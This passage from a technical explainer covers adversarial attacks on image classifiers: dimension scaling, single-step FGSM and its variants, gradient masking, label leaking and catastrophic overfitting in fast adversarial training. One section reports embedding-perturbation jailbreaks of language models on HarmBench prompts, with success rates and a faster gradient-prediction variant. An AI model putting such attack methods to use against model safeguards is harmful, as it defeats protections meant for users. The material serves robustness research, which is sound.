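De Palma and colleagues suggest that MNIST's uniform layout and black background make it easier for a network to keep digits far from the boundary. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with accuracy 16 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, and may have relied on noise-like patterns. Each dataset has only one image size, so these comparisons provide little evidence about how the distance scales with dimension.

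The share of images with an adversarial example within a given distance grew roughly in proportion to that distance, as it does for random networks, except at the shortest and longest distances. Training usually made the network confident on real images, which left fewer of them very close to a decision boundary.

For one idealised kind of training, the random-network results carry over exactly. Suppose a random network produces the true labels, and training picks at random from the random networks of the same kind that agree with the training labels. De Palma and colleagues show that, averaged over the possible labels, the chosen network has the same distribution as a fresh random network, so every flip probability stays the same, including that of the sign step. Real labels don't come from random networks, and ordinary training doesn't sample this way, so the argument is a useful reference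 point but doesn't predict how networks trained in practice behave.

### Enlarging images by copying pixels

To measure the effect of dimension after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained a convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. They gave every network the same number of parameters and spread out the filters to cover similar parts of the picture at every size.

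After ordinary training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the dimension by 64, so the norm should grow eightfold. Multi-step attacks also succeeded more often on larger images, although accuracy without an attack was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on dimension. It caused almost no loss of accuracy at first, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where that dependence had nearly disappeared.

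The main problem with this experiment is that copying pixels adds dimensions but no information. An enlarged image with 196,608 coordinates still has only 3,072 independent values, so more than 98% of the directions are unused. As with Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, larger images don't have to make a network more fragile. A network could average each block of copies and then apply the classifier for small images, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a network.

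Leftover random weights would explain the growth well. They might also explain why adversarial training removes it, since attacked images no longer consist of identical copies, and training on them changes weights that training on clean images leaves unchanged. Tanay and Griffin found no such growth when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier, which also fits this explanation if their training method left no random component in the weights. But the subspace theorem covers fully connected networks, and convolutional filters receive updates from every position in the image, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

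On the training images, however, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients fell steadily after about 50 passes through the data and stopped depending on dimension, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their initial gradient properties away from the training points. The measurement may exaggerate the contrast, because the loss gradient nearly vanishes on memorised images even if the logit gradients remain large.

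The same issue complicates a test of the linear prediction. On the largest images, attacks raised the loss about twice as much as predicted from the gradient at the original image. The excess could come from curvature in the logits or from the loss alone, whose gradient grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class.

### Changing the real resolution

Shrinking detailed photographs avoids the artificial copies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, starting from 256 pixels a side, and found essentially the same dependence on dimension. With adversarial training, networks using the full-size images were more accurate at a given vulnerability than those using the shrunken ones, so the additional pixels contained useful information.

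Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison more systematically in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes and tested a range of architectures, including some designed for robustness. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell consistently as resolution rose. Forcing the network into one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference narrowed at higher resolution.

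They also measured the share of the input space that each class occupies and found that it shrinks exponentially as resolution grows. For data this concentrated, geometric bounds such as that of Shafahi and colleagues do not guarantee that adversarial examples exist. A robust classifier could exist for such data, but ordinary training didn't produce one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the architecture or an interaction between the data and high-dimensional geometry.

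Shrinking images has the opposite problem to copying pixels, because the larger images contain more detail as well as more coordinates. That detail can include more of the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. A network that learned them would become more fragile at high resolution even if none of its initial randomness remained. So neither experiment can isolate the effect of the number of coordinates.

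Another approach compares networks at a fixed image size. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold, the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, two estimates of the dimension were about 250 and 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images.

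This correlation links robustness to dimension but doesn't test the explanation based on leftover weights. A network that completely ignored the unused directions would be robust along them, yet its set of confident inputs would extend in all of them and have a high dimension. Repeating the pixel-copying experiment with much smaller initial weights would test the explanation more directly. If leftover randomness causes the growth with $\sqrt d$, smaller initial weights should weaken it.

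## Single-step attacks and defences in practice

A single sign step was a powerful attack on trained networks from the start. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues measured these error rates:

| Network | Images | Budget | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
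| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so these networks are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks.)

The budgets were large. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, whereas about 5 levels would give an even chance of flipping a random network's prediction on a similar image. A person can still read the digits because nearly every pixel starts out close to black or white. The CIFAR-10 budget was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed images, which was about 0.5. These results show that one step works on trained networks, but they don't show how small that step can be.

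### Variants of the single step

FGSM raises the loss $J(x,y)$ on the correct label $y$. A targeted step instead lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big).$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This avoids the numerical problem described earlier for very confident networks, because the gradient of the loss on an unlikely class doesn't vanish. That gradient is close to the predicted class's logit gradient minus the target's, so the step narrows the gap between the two logits.

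A second variant takes a small random step before computing the gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, define it as

$$\tilde x=x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(z),\qquad x'=\tilde x+(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\tilde x,y)\big),$$

where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. On a linear function with many inputs, the random part achieves almost nothing, so with $\alpha=\epsilon/2$ this attack is only about half as strong as FGSM. It can beat FGSM only if the gradient at $x$ is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the budget.

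Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, start from a point $\eta$ drawn uniformly from the whole box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d$ and take a larger step:

$$x'=x+\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\eta+1.25\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

This version keeps about 86% of FGSM's effect on a linear function.

The $\ell_2$ variant is the gradient step, with $\epsilon$ now standing for its Euclidean length:

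$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2}.$$

A multi-step attack repeats a small sign step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the total change to the budget. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one grey level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16.

### One step compared with many

Kurakin and colleagues attacked two versions of Inception v3, a deep convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. One had ordinary training, and the other trained on a mixture of clean images and images altered by the targeted single step. Both classified about 78% of clean images correctly. Under targeted attacks, their accuracy was:

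| Training | Attack | 2 grey levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary | Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| On single-step images | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| On single-step images | Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

With a budget of 2 grey levels, one step does nearly as much damage to the ordinary network as many steps. Beyond 4 grey levels, a larger single step does no more damage, although under the linear prediction a larger budget should always change the classification of more images. The gradient at the original image therefore becomes unreliable within a few grey levels. Adversarial training made the second network look almost immune to single-step attacks but hardly protected it from attacks with many steps.

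Recent tests of vision-language models tend to be less useful for this comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used only a multi-step attack (PGD) on the images given to LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 without an attack, but its accuracy fell less under attack.

For language models, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, give a direct comparison. They perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words of a prompt, for prompts from a benchmark called HarmBench. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

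| Model | One sign step | Random start, then one step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 11.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 22.8% | 72.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 18.6% | 49.3% |

Ten steps succeeded nearly three times as often as one but took about ten times as long. On Qwen3-4B, the single step therefore produced more successes per second (0.65 against 0.18). An attacker who needs many adversarial examples might reasonably prefer the single step, but an evaluator testing whether a model is robust should not.

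Ciosek and colleagues also replaced the gradient calculation with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the values in one of the model's hidden layers, and then took a sign step along the prediction. On Qwen3-4B this roughly halved the success rate, to 6.8%, but let the attack process about 12 times as many prompts per second. They justify the linear prediction with the theory of very wide networks, where the hidden values and the gradient are jointly Gaussian, so the best prediction of one from the other is linear. The prediction also doesn't have to be exact, since a sign step still works when a fair share of its signs are wrong.

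A single step compares better with multi-step attacks when the attacker can't see the target's weights and has to compute the perturbation on another network. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random weights and kept only the adversarial images that the first copy misclassified. With a budget of 16 grey levels, the second copy also misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, compared with 46% for the multi-step version and 13% for the targeted multi-step attack. Without this selection, FGSM and its multi-step version were about equal, with error rates of 52% and 51%. Sign steps don't transfer between independent random networks, so this transfer must come from what the two copies learned.

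### Label leaking

FGSM sometimes makes a network more accurate. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images and found that it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 grey levels. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to choose its signs, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and the network can learn to use it during training.

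With a linear classifier, for example, the label is easy to recover. If there are two classes, FGSM subtracts $\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Suppose another unit multiplies each pixel by the corresponding sign of $w$ and adds up the results. The small changes to the pixels accumulate in this sum, just as they do in the attack itself. For a small colour image and a budget of 8 grey levels, they shift the sum by about 167, while an image unrelated to the pattern contributes only about 55. The sign of the sum therefore gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

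In a deep network, the pattern changes from image to image, which makes it harder to detect. But a linear classifier can separate the perturbations for different labels even in nearly random networks with one hidden layer, so the label information may still be easy to extract.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's own prediction in place of the true label. This changes the attack only on images that the network already gets wrong. On those images, a perturbation computed from the true label can leak that label and lead the network to the correct answer, which is how accuracy under attack can exceed accuracy on clean images. Label leaking also vanished with multi-step attacks, probably because their perturbations are less predictable. In the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, at most 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked, too few for anyone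 to have noticed.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation because the same rise in accuracy appeared when the attack didn't use true labels. According to the paper, a step along the gradient's signs can lower the loss after adversarial training, so the gradient is misleading.

### Gradient masking

Consider the loss along a single direction in input space. Let $t$ be the distance moved, with a budget of 1 either way, and suppose that the loss starts out as $1+t$. FGSM finds a positive slope at $t=0$, moves to $t=1$, and raises the loss from 1 to 2. Now bend the curve near the starting point and join these values with straight lines:

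| Position $t$ | −1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Loss after bending | 0 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 2 |

The slope at the starting point is now −1, so FGSM moves the wrong way, to $t=-1$, where the loss is 0. The bend covers only a tenth of the range, and the worst loss within the budget is still 2. The network is as vulnerable as before, but FGSM makes it look robust, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

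Masking can also defeat carelessly designed multi-step attacks. An attack that starts at zero and takes tiny steps climbs the small bump at $t=-0.05$ and stops there. An attack from a random starting point reaches the true maximum only if that point is to the right of $t=0.05$, which happens 47.5% of the time. Ten random starts all fail only about once in 630 attempts. Wong and colleagues therefore tested their networks with attacks of 50 steps and ten random restarts.

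Tramèr and colleagues showed that the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues had a masked gradient. With a budget of about 16 grey levels, three targeted attacks caused these error rates:

| Training | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| On single-step images | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

Replacing half of the step with random signs would halve the effect on a linear function, but it more than doubled the error rate on the adversarially trained network. It also worked better than two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than one based on the gradient.

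The gradient was larger on average than in the ordinary network, with a norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, but it pointed in a less useful direction. The single step reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach, down from 19%, and the cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

Perturbations computed on other networks also revealed the gradient masking. Those computed on an ordinary Inception v3 caused 35.6% errors in the adversarially trained one, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed from the trained model's own gradient. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so evaluators can treat it as a warning sign when transferred perturbations cause more errors.

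Tramèr and colleagues proposed training on perturbations from several fixed networks as well as from the network being trained. Because the fixed networks don't change, training can't weaken their perturbations. For Inception v3, the worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, and the single-step attack again produced 13% to 18% of the loss produced by the multi-step attack. The networks remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks that used their own weights.

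### Training on single steps as a gradient penalty

While the loss is nearly linear within the budget, training on FGSM examples has a simple effect. By the dual-norm argument given earlier, the loss on an attacked example is

$$J\big(x+\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xJ),y\big)\approx J(x,y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xJ(x,y)\|_1 .$$

Training on attacked examples is therefore approximately the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and attacked versions of each image equally, which makes the penalty $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_xJ\|_1$ (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Proposition 3). An $\ell_2$ attack instead gives a penalty on the gradient's Euclidean length.

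The penalty starts out large. In a random two-class network with 3,072 inputs, the absolute values of the output gradient's entries sum to about 63, and the same sum for the loss gradient averages about half that. With a budget of 8 grey levels on an image with evenly spread colour values, the full penalty is about 1.7, roughly twice the network's loss on clean images. The penalty grows like $\sqrt d$, so the same budget penalises gradients more strongly for larger images, which fits the finding that adversarial training weakens the dependence on dimension.

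For logistic regression, the loss on an attacked example is exactly

$$\ln\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big),$$

where $b$ is the bias. The penalty sits inside the loss and fades when the classifier is right by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, which never fades. When they applied such a penalty to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%, whereas adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon=0.25$.

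Adversarial training treats the attack's signs as constants when it updates the weights, because the sign function's derivative is zero wherever it exists. This still gives the correct gradient to first order, since the penalty $|g_i|$ on each derivative $g_i$ has slope $\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, the same factor that the fixed sign supplies.

This training reduced the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ in each pixel left it at 86.2%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, so training on them barely constrains the gradient.

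The penalty argument fails if the loss stops being linear. Training can lower the loss on FGSM examples by shrinking the gradient, which gives real protection near the input. It can also bend the loss, as in the one-dimensional example, without making the model any more robust. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum. The training objective can be just as low there as it is for a robust model.

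### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

For several years, researchers regarded FGSM training as a failure and trained against multi-step attacks instead, which took several times as much computation. Wong and colleagues revived FGSM training by adding the uniform random start. After about six minutes of training on one graphics card, their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 8 grey levels. On ImageNet, they reached 43% with a budget of 2 grey levels after 12 hours of training, while an earlier fast method took 52 hours.

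Most of the speed-up came from better learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic. On the same hardware, these cut the time for training against a seven-step attack from 4,966 minutes with the original code to 17.5 minutes, a factor of 284. Replacing the seven steps with one made training another 2.8 times faster.

Training on single-step attacks gave real protection, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues tested two small networks with an exact verification method, which can prove that no perturbation of an image within a budget of 0.1 causes a misclassification. It certified 96.8% of test images for the network trained on single-step attacks and 96.7% for the one trained on multi-step attacks. Gradient masking can't inflate these figures, because the method doesn't use gradients to search for attacks.

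Without the random start, the same CIFAR-10 training ended with 0% accuracy under the multi-step attack. The network had been fairly robust, but lost its robustness within a couple of passes over the data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They could detect it by running a five-step attack on a single batch of training images, and they kept some robustness by stopping training early. The stopped network had 38.9% accuracy under attack, but only 71% on clean images, compared with 85% for a network trained to the end.

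Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed the collapse in an 18-layer residual network, ResNet-18, trained on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images. Around the 23rd pass over the data, they measured:

| | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under a multi-step attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
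| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone who tested this network only with FGSM would have concluded that its robustness had doubled.

### Measuring local linearity

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y),\,\nabla_xJ(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniform on the box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d$. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box and is close to 0 if the two gradients are typically perpendicular.

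Random networks score highly on this measure without any training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a random convolutional network with one hidden layer and many filters has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any budget, and close to 1 when the budget is small. We can calculate the value for wide, fully connected ReLU networks. If $\theta_l$ is the angle in radians between the two signals entering hidden layer $l$, the alignment of the output gradients is

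$$\prod_{l=1}^{H}\Big(1-\frac{\theta_l}{\pi}\Big),$$

because a share $\theta_l/\pi$ of the units in that layer switch on or off. For a budget of 8 grey levels, random noise turns the input by about 1.8 degrees. The alignment is then 0.99 with one hidden layer and about 0.85 with 17.

ResNet-18 also started at 0.85. This match is closer than we should expect, since the calculation ignores the residual connections and normalisation layers. The calculation still explains why FGSM training works at first. The random weights make the network nearly linear within the perturbation budget, so a single step finds perturbations almost as damaging as those from many steps. Before the collapse, the average loss under the multi-step attack was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Nothing in the training objective keeps the network locally linear, and losing that linearity turned out to be an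 easy way to lower the training loss.

A single filter can be enough to cause this collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it when they trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One had become a Laplace filter, which detects edges by subtracting the neighbouring pixels from a multiple of the central one. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

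On a uniform grey patch of brightness 128, a 3 by 3 Laplace filter with 8 in the centre and −1 elsewhere outputs zero. Random noise of up to 10 grey levels changes that output by about 49, so if the bias is small, the noise alone decides whether the unit is on. A random filter of the same Euclidean length has a typical output of about 1,090 on the same patch, so the same noise rarely switches its unit. Smooth regions fill much of an ordinary photograph, so with a large Laplace filter, a tiny perturbation can change the gradient almost completely.

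### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because it trains the network on more varied perturbations, including some from the interior of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against a ten-step attack and moving every perturbation to a corner of the box, which removed that variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the usual method.

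"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the random start and larger step produce perturbations with the same average Euclidean length as a plain sign step of about 7. Training with that plain step and early stopping gave 45.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a plain step of the full 8.

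A shorter step only delays the collapse, which returns with a larger budget or longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6 to 9 grey levels, but that accuracy under attack was 0% at 10. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass over the data to the 70th.

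*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start helps because it lets training recover when a collapse begins. Plain FGSM training also stayed robust when a few batches of multi-step training followed each collapse. The two accounts are compatible, since an attack from a random start can get past a small bend in the loss and find a damaging perturbation again.

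### Keeping the gradient aligned

The remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misalignment to the loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y),\nabla_xJ(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking the gradient doesn't reduce it. They used $\lambda=0.2$ for a budget of 8 grey levels and $\lambda=2$ for 16. Without early stopping, ResNet-18 reached these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a strong multi-step attack:

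| Training method | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step attack | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step attack | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, which is strong evidence that the loss of local linearity causes the collapse. However, it made FGSM training take about three times as long, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. At 8 grey levels, training against a two-step attack should be faster than GradAlign and produced slightly more robust networks. GradAlign is more useful at 16 grey levels, where two-step training often collapsed too.

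Catastrophic overfitting is also less regular than these results suggest. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at budgets of 2, 4 or 6 grey levels. FGSM training with the random start collapsed at 6, leaving 0.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 20.6% without the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

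### Explanations and fixes since 2025

GradAlign prevents the collapse but doesn't explain why it happens so easily during training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images so that a network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They found that perturbations of collapsed networks contain universal triggers that distinguish the classes. This would explain why ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%, about as high as its accuracy on clean images, and it makes the collapse closely related to label leaking. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, cites a 2025 method that applies the same idea, preventing the collapse by eliminating label information.

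*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) scores how much a network relies on features that several classes share, as robust networks partly do. After the collapse, the score dropped to 2.1 as accuracy under attack fell to almost zero. This fits the backdoor account, since a network that can identify the class from the perturbation has less use for shared features. But the score and robustness fell at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the other.

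*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to weight drift that doesn't show up in the training loss. This is possible in the one-dimensional example, where the loss on FGSM examples can fall while the worst loss within the budget stays the same.

Other recent fixes change the attack instead of straightening the loss. *SORA* (2026) uses second-order attacks, which account for curvature, and aims to do so without extra computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes perturbations limited by an $\ell_p$ norm, without added noise. The participation ratio is roughly the number of coordinates that make up most of a vector's length. A sign step moves every pixel by the full budget, even where the derivative is almost zero and its sign could easily change. With a finite $p$, the best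 step moves those pixels less, so it relies more on derivatives whose signs are likely to stay the same.
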